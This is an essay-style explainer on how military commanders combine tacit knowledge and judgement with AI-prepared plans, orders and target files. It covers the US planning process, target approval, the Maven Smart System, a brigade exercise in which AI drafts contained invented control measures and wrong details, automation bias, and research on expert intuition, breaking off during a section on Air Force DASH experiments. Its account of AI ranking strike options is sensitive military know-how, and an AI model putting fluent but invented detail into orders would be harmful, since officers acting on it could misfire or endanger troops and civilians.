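# Tacit knowledge and human judgement in military command when commanders rely on AI-prepared documents

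## What does a military commander decide, and where do AI-prepared documents come in?

A military commander is an officer who holds legal authority over a force and answers personally for what it does. Commanders decide what their units will try to achieve, where to put the most strength, how much risk to run and when to open fire. They see little of the battlefield themselves. A staff reads the orders from above, studies the enemy and the ground, and turns its findings into summaries, estimates, plans, tables and target files. The commander bases decisions on those documents and on conversations with the people who wrote them.

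In the 2020s, software began to help write the documents that commanders use. An AI-prepared document is a summary, estimate, plan, order or target file that software has drafted, ranked or filled in for a person to use. Such a document can be accurate and still lack something an experienced officer would have added, because experienced officers have tacit knowledge, which people use in acting or judging but cannot fully put into words. Commanders can now draw on both, and sometimes the document will conflict with their own sense of the situation.

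### Commander, staff and intent

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, US Army captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe how a commander and staff divide their work. The commander frames the problem, defines success, picks the decisive effort and accepts the risk. The staff keeps running estimates (each section's continuing assessment of its own field, such as fuel or enemy strength), compares options, coordinates the timing of different units and turns the commander's guidance into orders that others can follow.

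An essay from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, goes further, arguing that the commander "and nobody else" should be responsible for the decision, and that the commander's experience and judgement matter most in getting it right. But a commander who signs a plan unread is still fully responsible for it, even though they have used no judgement. Much of the worry about AI in headquarters is that commanders will do this.

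No commander can decide everything. Western armies follow a doctrine called mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and the result wanted and leaves the method to subordinates. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* reproduces NATO's definition of it as a style that "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'". A brigade commander might tell a battalion to keep the enemy off the near bank of a river until dusk so that another unit can withdraw, and let the battalion choose which crossings to block. The battalion commander knows the purpose, so can change the method without asking if the enemy turns up somewhere unexpected. The Army text in The Lightning Press' *Mission Command* justifies the doctrine by pointing out that routes become impassable, units use up supplies faster than anyone planned, and the leader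 on the spot often understands this best.

Mission command goes back to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century, whose generals found that distance and speed had made battles impossible to direct from the centre. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* draws on lectures by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who thought the secret of the later German system lay in what was "unstated or not communicated to one another". On that reading, officers who understood each other could leave a great deal out of an order, but software that reads the order has only the stated part to work from. American practice has lagged behind the doctrine. In *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, conceded that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere".

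### The seven steps and their paperwork

The US Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. The current manual is *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), but the steps are older. A chart in the Army's superseded *Staff Organization and Operations* shows the same sequence, with three warning orders issued along the way. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to hold a river line for two days.

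| Step | What happens | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The staff reads the division's order and works out how much time it has | First warning order, which tells the battalions what is coming |
| Mission analysis | The staff lists the tasks, limits and assumptions, and studies the enemy and the ground | Intelligence estimate with maps of likely enemy moves; restated mission; commander's intent and guidance; second warning order |
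| Course of action development | The staff devises two or three ways to hold the river | A written statement and a sketch for each course of action |
| Course of action analysis | The staff plays each plan against an enemy that reacts (a war game) | War-game record; synchronisation matrix, a table of which unit does what and when |
| Course of action comparison | The staff scores the plans against criteria such as speed and expected losses | Decision matrix, a table of the scores |
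| Course of action approval | The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back | Final guidance; third warning order |
| Orders production | The staff writes up the chosen plan | Operation order in five paragraphs, with annexes |

The result of a decision matrix depends on the weight given to each criterion, although the matrix looks like the most objective of these documents. Suppose the staff marks two plans out of five, with higher marks better. Plan A gets 5 for speed and 2 for protecting the troops; plan B gets 2 and 4. With equal weights, A wins by 7 to 6. If protection counts double, B wins by 10 to 9, though nothing about the river or the enemy has changed. Somebody chose the weights, and a commander who looks only at the totals has accepted that person's view of what matters, even if a program did the adding.

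All this takes time that staffs rarely have. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters may use a third of the time before an operation and must leave the rest to the units below it for their own planning. An older Army lessons-learned handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, records that units short of time often skipped steps, and that a decade of observations pointed to a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail. Trainers continued to see poor planning, and in *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced a new handbook meant to reverse the trend. So the fair comparison for an AI-assisted plan is the plan a tired staff would have produced in the same hours, possibly without the war game.

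### How a target file reaches approval

Targets go through a separate process that runs alongside the planning. Under US joint doctrine, a target file, or target folder, begins when an analyst proposes a place, an object or a person as a target. Analysts record what the target is, exactly where it is, what it does for the enemy and what striking it would achieve, and attach the images and reports that support each statement. Intelligence specialists then vet the file by checking its facts. Planners and military lawyers validate it by asking whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the rules of engagement and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. The staff also checks the no-strike list of places such as hospitals, matches a weapon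 to the target and estimates how many civilians the strike might hurt.

The commander, or an officer the commander has delegated this power to, approves or rejects the target. If the expected civilian harm is higher, someone more senior decides. When a target appears suddenly and may soon move, the same people have only minutes to decide. A file can also go out of date while it waits. A building that held soldiers last year may hold families now, so a strike can be a disaster even when every entry in the file looks complete.

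### What the software does

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers options or recommendations, which a human may accept or reject. Many newer ones contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can summarise, answer questions and draft documents. These systems help a staff in three ways, and each kind of help goes wrong differently.

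Software that extracts and summarises lists the tasks, deadlines and limits in a long order or a pile of reports. When it fails, it is usually because it has left something out. The summary doesn't show that a task is missing, so somebody has to check the original to find it.

Drafting turns a decision that people have already made into a finished order, timeline or report. The risk here is that the text reads well but contains a wrong or invented detail. The planners can catch the error if they have time to compare the draft with what they decided, and do so.

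Ranking and recommending go further, because the software puts one option above another. When an officer receives three strike options in order of time to target, the list reflects a judgement about which criteria matter, much as the decision matrix does, and about which options to leave out. To check the ranking, the officer needs to know both the criteria and the omitted options.

In practice these activities overlap. When staffs read an order, they look for implied tasks, which the order does not state but the mission requires. If software lists these tasks, the list already includes a judgement about what the mission requires, even if everyone in the headquarters calls it a summary.

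People can rely on any of this output too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following a wrong output or by missing something the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting or discounting an automated output even though it is at least as good as the alternative. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that junior leaders will probably tend to show automation bias, following AI recommendations without further scrutiny as confidence in the systems grows, especially under time pressure.

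### The Maven Smart System

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, its main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence, planning and targeting data, for extraction, drafting and ranking. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, trace the platform to Project Maven. The Pentagon founded that project in 2017, when its drones were filming more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and still builds the platform, which puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

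Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. A user can select a boxed object, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result in the same system. The LLM tools available alongside these functions include Maven Threads, which works on documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which supplies assistants with access to an organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has described LLMs helping analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, work that doctrine assigns to the commander and the planners.

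These LLM functions ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026, while renegotiating a 2025 contract, Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to news reports, the US military still used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. CSIS could not establish which model would replace Claude. An officer who has learned where one model tends to make mistakes has to learn this again for its replacement.

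The best-known evidence for Maven's value comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the output of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. Mande and Allen also assert that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour or judgement. They may be right, but they give figures only for speed and headcount, not for accuracy.

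Use of Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the plan in May 2024 was for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. By May 2025 there were reportedly more than 20,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, and linked the jump to the war with Iran. The war may explain less than Mazol implied, because Palantir had already claimed that the number of users doubled every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users in May 2025 would have become about 50,000 by January and roughly 125,000 by September even without the war.

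On 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven Smart System accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands covered, according to Vincent (2026) in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Vincent puts the ceiling of Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By late November the Coast Guard was pursuing the system too, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered in March that Maven become a program of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. He also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, since renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Experts have asked the office to publish more about its work, as it did under its old name, according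 to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

Maven is no longer used only for targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) summarises remarks in which Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's uses. A growing share of the material that reaches commanders therefore passes through one platform, even on subjects far removed from strikes.

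### One brigade's orders

The captains' article for the Modern War Institute describes AI help on a smaller scale and shows which documents the AI worked on. All three captains served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete operation orders, each in about 23 hours. By the one-third rule, that is the right planning time for an operation about 70 hours away.

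When the division's order arrived, the staff used an AI tool to extract the tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines. People checked the list, and the brigade sent its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. A separate tool then produced a structured first draft of the mission analysis, which the operations officer brought to the briefing instead of a folder of marked-up notes.

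The captains think the third use mattered most. At the twelfth hour, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through the defence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers interrupted to add details. Software transcribed the talk, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft brigade order in the correct format. AI tools also drafted warning orders, timelines and synchronisation tables, and did much of the work of keeping them consistent as the plan changed. Finally, the brigade's executive officer used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main effort breaks through half an hour early.

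The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander worked out courses of action by hand at the map, without AI. The brigade also did not use AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorize fire, accept risk or sign orders. This was a decision about doctrine, and others are dividing the work differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action.

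The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance) in reversed order, plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Any of these mistakes in a published order could have led a unit to miss a link-up or fire on its own side. The captains write that the section chiefs caught them because the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated.

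This first-hand report is useful but has the usual weaknesses of one. No second brigade did the same planning without AI. The captains do not count the errors or give the hours spent finding them, and nobody knows which errors the section chiefs missed. The tools also ran on a connected, unclassified network that no enemy was jamming. The captains worry about this themselves, and want every brigade to name a validator for each type of document before it adopts AI and to rehearse planning without the tools.

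They make their largest claim about the headset, saying that the machine invented nothing in the tactical concept and "preserved and formalized command thought". But it could do this only with thoughts that somebody spoke aloud. The transcript did not include anything the officers at the map knew but did not mention in those twenty minutes about the ground or the battalion commanders who would have to fight on it.

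## What does a commander know that cannot be written down?

The officers at Fort Polk could have left things out of the headset transcript for different reasons. Perhaps nobody asked, or someone had a bad feeling about a crossing that he couldn't put into words, or everyone at the map took something so much for granted that mentioning it would have seemed odd. A longer checklist would help in the first case, but it would do little for an officer who cannot say what he has noticed. Philosophers have argued for decades about what such an officer knows.

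### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. An officer who knows that a tank weighs over 40 tonnes can say so, but shows knowledge of how to steady a frightened platoon by doing it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that skill of this sort cannot in general consist of consulting rules very fast, though many people assume it does. People can consult rules badly, by picking the wrong rule or applying the right one at the wrong moment. If doing anything well required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require another rule, and so on without end. At some point a person has to act intelligently without consulting a rule. An officer who has memorised the chapter on river defence must still recognise when to commit the reserve, and a second chapter on when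 to use the first would also require judgement to apply.

Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a certain way of riding is a way for you to do it. But on their account the rider need not be able to describe that way in words, so a commander could still know a great deal without being able to put it into words.

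The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit" for knowledge of this kind and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he gives the example of recognising a face. People can pick out a friend among a thousand strangers but cannot say how. Polanyi explained that they attend *from* the details *to* the face, and lose sight of the whole if they focus on the details, much as a pianist stumbles when thinking about fingers. Similarly, a brigade commander who hears a company report by radio may come away sure that the company is close to breaking. That judgement came from the pitch of the voice or a pause, but the commander was attending to the company's condition and might not be able to name the cue. An AI-prepared summary of the same call might accurately read "in contact, two wounded, holding" and still omit what alarmed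 the commander.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought people had begun to use Polanyi's word "tacit" for too many kinds of knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorted them by what stops people from writing them down.

Some knowledge could easily be written down but is left unsaid. For example, a logistics officer might know that one battalion always reports more working vehicles than it has, but leave this out of the estimate because including it would be rude.

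Other knowledge is bodily. An engineer walking along a riverbank feels that it will not carry tanks. Collins did not think such knowledge mysterious. Physicists can write down the rules for balancing a bicycle. Human riders are too slow to follow them, but a machine might be fast enough.

Collins thought a community's knowledge was much harder to capture. Riding a bicycle through city traffic takes more than balance, because the rider has to know what drivers there expect of each other, and learns this by living among them. Officers learn in the same way what a particular general means by "as soon as possible", and how many casualties a battalion may take before it can pull back without disgrace. Boyd described this kind of knowledge when he credited German success to what officers left unstated. Collins doubted that a machine could acquire it without taking part in the community's life.

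He had evidence that documents alone may not be enough even for highly trained readers. In the early 1970s he followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues (1998), psychologists who studied the subject for the US Army, write in *Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* that some knowledge stays tacit because a division of labour has scattered it and no single person has all of it. In a headquarters, for example, the intelligence section may know that the enemy has moved its bridging equipment, and the engineers may know that the river has dropped, but nobody has put the two together. A program that reads every section's running estimate could make this kind of tacit knowledge explicit, and might do so better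 than a tired chief of staff.

### The trained glance

Soldiers had a name for some of this knowledge long before philosophers took it up. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called it *coup d'oeil*, the stroke of the eye. The phrase originally meant taking in ground and distances at a glance. Clausewitz widened it to include the mind's quick grasp of a truth that most people would miss or would reach only after long study. He paired it with determination, the courage to act on that insight when later reports seem to contradict it. A commander needs both because reports in war are often wrong and the time to check them runs out.

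Clausewitz described the ability well but could say little about how it works. The best-known modern account comes from a study of firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average. The study was for the US Army, which wanted to know how experts decide under pressure before it built software to help them. Each commander described at least one difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over it along a timeline, asking at each point what else the commander could have done.

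The commanders kept saying that they had not made any decisions, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the 156 points where they could have acted differently, the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the usual way for it, usually in under a minute. They compared options at 18 of the remaining points and had to invent a response at 11.

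From this the researchers developed the recognition-primed decision model, which runs in four steps:

1. The commander sees cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the age of the building, and recognises a familiar kind of situation. The memory is rarely of one particular fire. Hundreds of house fires have merged into a general pattern.
2. The pattern brings with it goals, an idea of what is causing what, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action with one or two others behind it.
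3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for the point where it would go wrong.
4. The commander then acts, adjusts the action, or drops it and takes the next one. If events break the expectations, the commander starts again by asking what kind of situation this really is.

A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign under a highway overpass while two firefighters held on to her. Their commander imagined fitting the usual rescue harness and realized that it fastened at the front, but she was face down. He rejected a strap for the same reason, then tried to think of another way to use it and found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind, and called for it. He decided in less than a minute, considering the options one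 at a time without comparing them.

The belt was also not the best answer. It was made to fit over a thick coat, and the woman slid through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better. Experienced people can find a workable option very quickly by recognising a familiar pattern, but they may never think of a better option that fits no such pattern. A list of options from software might help here, if it arrives within the minute.

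Another officer led his crew into a burning house and put water on the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not match one another as they would in a normal house fire.

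The explanation fits in a sentence, so in one sense the officer's knowledge is now written down. But a recruit who reads that sentence still won't know how quiet is too quiet. Reading that another officer pulled his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy won't teach the recruit when to leave a roof, either. Every roof feels spongy to a beginner, and the researchers saw no way to describe how a dangerous one feels different.

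The study has limits. It relied on memory, and more than a third of the incidents were over a year old. The researchers inferred many of the decision points themselves, sometimes by suggesting options the commander had never considered. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and they did not set out to judge whether the decisions were right. However, the interviewers always looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another description only when they found none, which guarded against a bias toward finding intuition.

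A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had seen. With more time, colleagues to consult and no familiar pattern, these experts deliberated more often, comparing or inventing options at 12 of the 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. Planning a river defence over 23 hours looks more like the pumping station fire than the house fire, so the model probably applies better to a commander in the middle of a battle than to the same commander at a planning table.

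Researchers soon tested the idea on military officers. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied the anti-air warfare officers of Aegis cruisers, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence ships at the time. Of the steps these officers took to work out what was going on, 87% consisted of matching features of the situation to past experience. In another 12%, they constructed a story to explain events that did not fit. In 94% of cases, they chose what to do by recognising a tactic that the rules of engagement already provided. So most of the possible actions were written down, but the officers needed their experience to decide what the dot on the screen was.

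In 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The disaster led the Navy to start funding research on how its officers make decisions. According to Shattuck and Lewis Miller, the US Army wrote parts of this way of thinking about decisions into its 2003 field manual on mission command.

### When does intuition deserve trust?

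Gary Klein was known for admiring expert judgement, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for exposing its errors. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he came to know them and could tell how each would do in combat. He later learned from the officer school's figures that his unit's predictions were close to worthless, but the feeling of insight persisted.

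The two men spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, published in 2009, accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". It follows that there must be something to recognise and that the person must have had a chance to learn it. They therefore set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

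- The environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes. The expert need not be able to name the cues.
- The expert has had long practice in that environment, with feedback that came quickly and was clear.

A commander's confidence in an intuition does not show that it is reliable. People feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions, and a thin but consistent set of facts can make them surer than a rich and messy one. A commander who says he "just knows" is telling the staff how sure he feels. To judge how far to trust the intuition, they would have to ask where he learned it and how often he found out that he was wrong.

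By 2015, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers had reached a clear consensus that expertise in decision-making exists but emerges only under identifiable conditions.

Kahneman and Klein cite warfare and poker as environments that are uncertain but regular enough to learn, because good moves reliably improve the odds. But "warfare" covers many judgements, and they stress that professionals are usually expert in only some parts of their job. The rough gradings below apply their two conditions to separate command tasks. They rest on argument, since nobody in this literature has measured officers task by task.

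| What the commander judges | Regular cues? | Quick, clear feedback? | Trust in intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the ground will carry vehicles | Yes: soil, slope, recent rain | Yes, the same day | High on familiar ground |
| Whether a subordinate unit is near its limit | Fairly: voices, delays, small mistakes | Usually within days | High if the commander knows the people |
| What an enemy unit will do in the next hour | Fairly, while it keeps its habits | Good in exercises, patchy in war | Moderate |
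| Who is inside a building | Sometimes | Poor if nobody visits after a strike | Low |
| What the enemy's leaders intend this month | Weak, and they try to deceive | Late and open to dispute | Low |
| How a campaign will change enemy politics | Almost none | Years later, if ever | Very low |

The psychologist James Shanteau, in a review that Kahneman and Klein draw on, also found real expertise among photo interpreters and test pilots but poor performance among intelligence analysts. A photo interpreter labelling vehicles sees the same few types again and again, while an analyst forecasting what a government will do next year meets each case once.

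Armies have more trouble meeting the condition about practice than the one about regularity. The fire commanders had been to hundreds of house fires, but an officer may command a battalion only once, for a couple of years, and may never do so against a capable enemy. Even if warfare can be learned, very few officers could have had enough practice to learn it. Exercises provide some of that practice, as long as the troops who play the enemy behave like the real one. An officer whose instincts come from a different war can be worse off than one with no instincts at all.

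Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, a commander who raids every village that looks hostile may turn the villagers hostile, then take their hostility as evidence that the raids were justified.

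### Attempts to write it down

People can put some tacit knowledge into words if they are asked in the right way. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test showed it, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The list became a training course for new nurses, and Kahneman and Klein report that the course has spread widely. The method worked because the signs were regular, there were many cases, and a blood test showed whether the nurses were right.

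The US Army tried something similar with its leaders, with weaker results. Hedlund and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Sternberg, drew on interviews in which 81 officers told a story about something they had learned on the job that nobody had taught them. The team turned the lessons into written tests for platoon leaders, company commanders and battalion commanders. In one question for company commanders, the battalion commander tends to take bad news out on whoever brings it. The company commander rates possible responses, such as bringing a solution with every problem, talking to the sergeant major, or telling the boss as little as possible, on a scale from 1 to 9. The score is higher when the ratings are closer to those of a group of highly regarded officers, and an answer counts for less if those officers disagreed among themselves.

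The researchers gave the tests to 562 officers in 44 battalions and compared their scores with leadership ratings from their superiors, peers and subordinates. Platoon leaders with better scores got slightly better ratings from their superiors, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. A correlation of 0.20 means that the score accounts for about 4% of the differences in ratings. Their peers' ratings were almost unrelated to the scores. For company commanders, the test as a whole predicted some of the peers' ratings, with correlations of about 0.20, but only the questions on handling the boss predicted the boss's ratings. The only impressive correlation, 0.42 for battalion commanders, comes from 24 people and is one of six the researchers calculated for that group.

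These effects are small, but the test predicted ratings better than a test of verbal ability did. Among platoon leaders and company commanders, scores were unrelated to time in the job, which fits the researchers' view that people differ in what they learn from experience.

The inventories also leave out most of this subject. The team deliberately excluded tactical knowledge and kept to the handling of people. Knowledge is also no longer tacit once it has been written into a multiple-choice question. The inventories mostly captured knowledge that Collins would call merely unsaid, such as how to deal with a bad-tempered colonel, which an army could put in a handbook if it wanted to.

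Handbooks are the oldest attempt to write down what a commander knows. In *From aye, aye to AI*, John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal with a doctorate in computer science, points out that doctrine and a large language model both compress a vast amount of past experience into a form that one officer can use. He then lists five differences. An officer can read doctrine and trace a claim in it back to a committee and a campaign, while the reasons for a model's answer lie in billions of numbers. Doctrine has known authors who approved it. It explains why an action should work, whereas a model produces likely words. Doctrine goes wrong when it falls behind the times, while a model's errors are fluent inventions. The Australian definition also calls doctrine "authoritative but requires judgement in application", so an officer has to work out what it means in each case, whereas a model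 can produce an answer that needs no such work.

Harvey is right about authorship, although an assistant that searches approved documents can show which passage it used. His point about likely words is weaker, because it describes how a model produces its output and is little evidence of what the model had to learn to predict well. The fifth difference seems to me the important one. Doctrine writers know they have left something out and expect the officer to supply it. The same things may be missing from a finished AI-drafted plan, but the gap is not visible. Harvey thinks good design could fix this, with assistants that bring up assumptions and press the officer to justify a plan.

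A more ambitious proposal is for software to learn directly from the commander. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical AI agent called "Niner+" that accompanies an officer through years of training and exercises. By the time the officer commands a battlegroup of perhaps a thousand soldiers, the agent has learned how the officer thinks, what they tend to overlook and how they behave when tired. It checks plans, plays the enemy and warns when the commander is about to advance beyond the fuel supply.

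The agent would have many examples of what the commander decided but far fewer of what the commander noticed, unless a microphone or camera happened to catch it. It is also difficult for one system both to copy an officer and to correct that officer's blind spots. To learn that a habit is a mistake, the agent needs some standard other than the officer's own choices, and for most tactical decisions in peacetime the only standard is an umpire's opinion.

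IBM's Watson for Oncology is closer to a warning than to the encouraging precedent the article presents. Cancer specialists at one New York hospital trained the system largely on invented patients, according to their own preferences, and in 2018 the medical news outlet STAT reported internal documents that described unsafe recommendations. The system reproduced a small group's habits in places where they did not fit.

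The article is more persuasive about the dangers. Commanders who lean on the agent may lose the *coup d'oeil* it was meant to support, which is part of the wider question of how officers gain experience. A young, newly arrived intelligence officer will struggle to convince a commander that an agent trusted for years is wrong. If the commander dies, the successor inherits an agent that has more knowledge of the unit than they do and reasons like the previous commander. The article questions whether the successor, despite holding the authority, would really be in command.

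### Can a machine learn it anyway?

The political scientist James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks that attempts to automate Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting misunderstand what commanders do. He says Boyd emphasised orientation, whereas armies usually take the lesson to be that the faster side wins. Orientation is the mixture of inheritance, culture, past experience and present circumstances that determines what a person notices. Without it, observations have little meaning, however quickly they arrive.

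Johnson also argues that a system trained on past cases will keep meeting new ones that differ from them, because the enemy reacts, small events have large effects and, as Clausewitz thought, every war obeys its own peculiar law. For nuclear war, the system has no past cases to learn from. He says that people in a new situation can infer the best explanation from limited evidence and notice when their own thinking has gone wrong, but that machines cannot. He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement human judgement of the strategic environment, let alone replace it, and that the spread of AI makes human commanders more important.

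His argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. He grants that AI can sift intelligence, point out unexpected patterns and improve prediction, which sounds much like complementing human judgement. He also limits himself to narrow AI, such as face recognition and Siri, and accepts that a more general system could complete Boyd's whole cycle alone. He published in July 2022, and his account of AI has dated more than his account of war. The models that staffs now use can read an order written that morning and propose a plan for a situation that appears in no training set, so his description of AI as "static, pre-defined, and isolated" is hard to defend.

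The main reply to Johnson uses Polanyi's own example of recognising a face. Nobody can state the rules for doing this, but computers learned to do it when programmers gave them millions of faces instead of rules. For decades, our inability to state the rules had seemed a reason why computers would never do it well. If people can learn a pattern from examples without being able to describe it, perhaps a program can too.

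There is old evidence that this works even for professional judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's answers to capture how that person weighed the 11 scores. On new patients, the formula almost always did better than the clinician it imitated, because it captured the clinician's unstated policy and applied it the same way every time, which the clinician did not. Language models have taken this much further. Nobody gave them rules for what a polite refusal sounds like or what an order implies. They learned these conventions from the traces left in text by people who shared them, which is a problem for Collins as well as for Johnson.

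Johnson's picture of war also undermines the intuition he defends. If war were so irregular that nothing learned from the past could help, experienced commanders would have no patterns to recognise either, and their intuition would be luck. Kahneman and Klein say of such cases that they do not believe in magic. Johnson needs war to be regular enough for Clausewitz's genius to learn but too irregular for a machine, and he doesn't show that it is both. He could answer that commanders also draw on what they know about people in general, including their fear, pride and exhaustion. I think that's true, but a model trained on what people have written about fear and pride has some of that knowledge too.

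The reply also has a weakness, because the clinicians and the formulas in Goldberg's study worked from the same 11 numbers. A commander has the written report but can also draw on the voice on the radio, a walk along the riverbank and ten years' acquaintance with the officer who wrote it. No program can learn from cues that nobody recorded, however good it is at finding patterns. Kahneman and Klein add that a useful algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. Identifying vehicles in drone video meets most of these requirements, but judging whether an enemy brigade will break tonight meets very few, and an enemy who learns what the software looks for will deliberately change it.

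Armies are recording more every year, so the boundary between what can and cannot be written down will move. If a headquarters kept all its radio traffic and noted which units later gave way, a model might learn to detect exhaustion in a voice better than any officer, because it would be trained on far more voices. Sensors could likewise capture what an officer now learns by touch, such as how soft a riverbank is. The knowledge that a unit's members share is harder to collect because they keep creating it as they work together. After one bad night, two battalion commanders may no longer trust each other's reports, and the whole brigade will know by morning even though nobody has written it down.

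## How good are AI-prepared plans and assessments, and what do they leave out?

Software cannot use knowledge that nobody has recorded, but a headquarters records a great deal, and recent software has outperformed trained people at some parts of turning those records into plans. The strongest evidence comes from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments the US Air Force has run since 2025. Software companies get about two weeks to build a planning tool, and the Air Force compares the results with what its own people produce unaided.

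### The DASH experiments

Most participants in these experiments are air battle managers, who follow a fight on screen and direct aircraft and weapons. Each DASH covers one part of their job. The second, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). One target might need a bomb on one aircraft, a different weapon on another, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Working this out by hand took about ten minutes. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software to rank the choices, and two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

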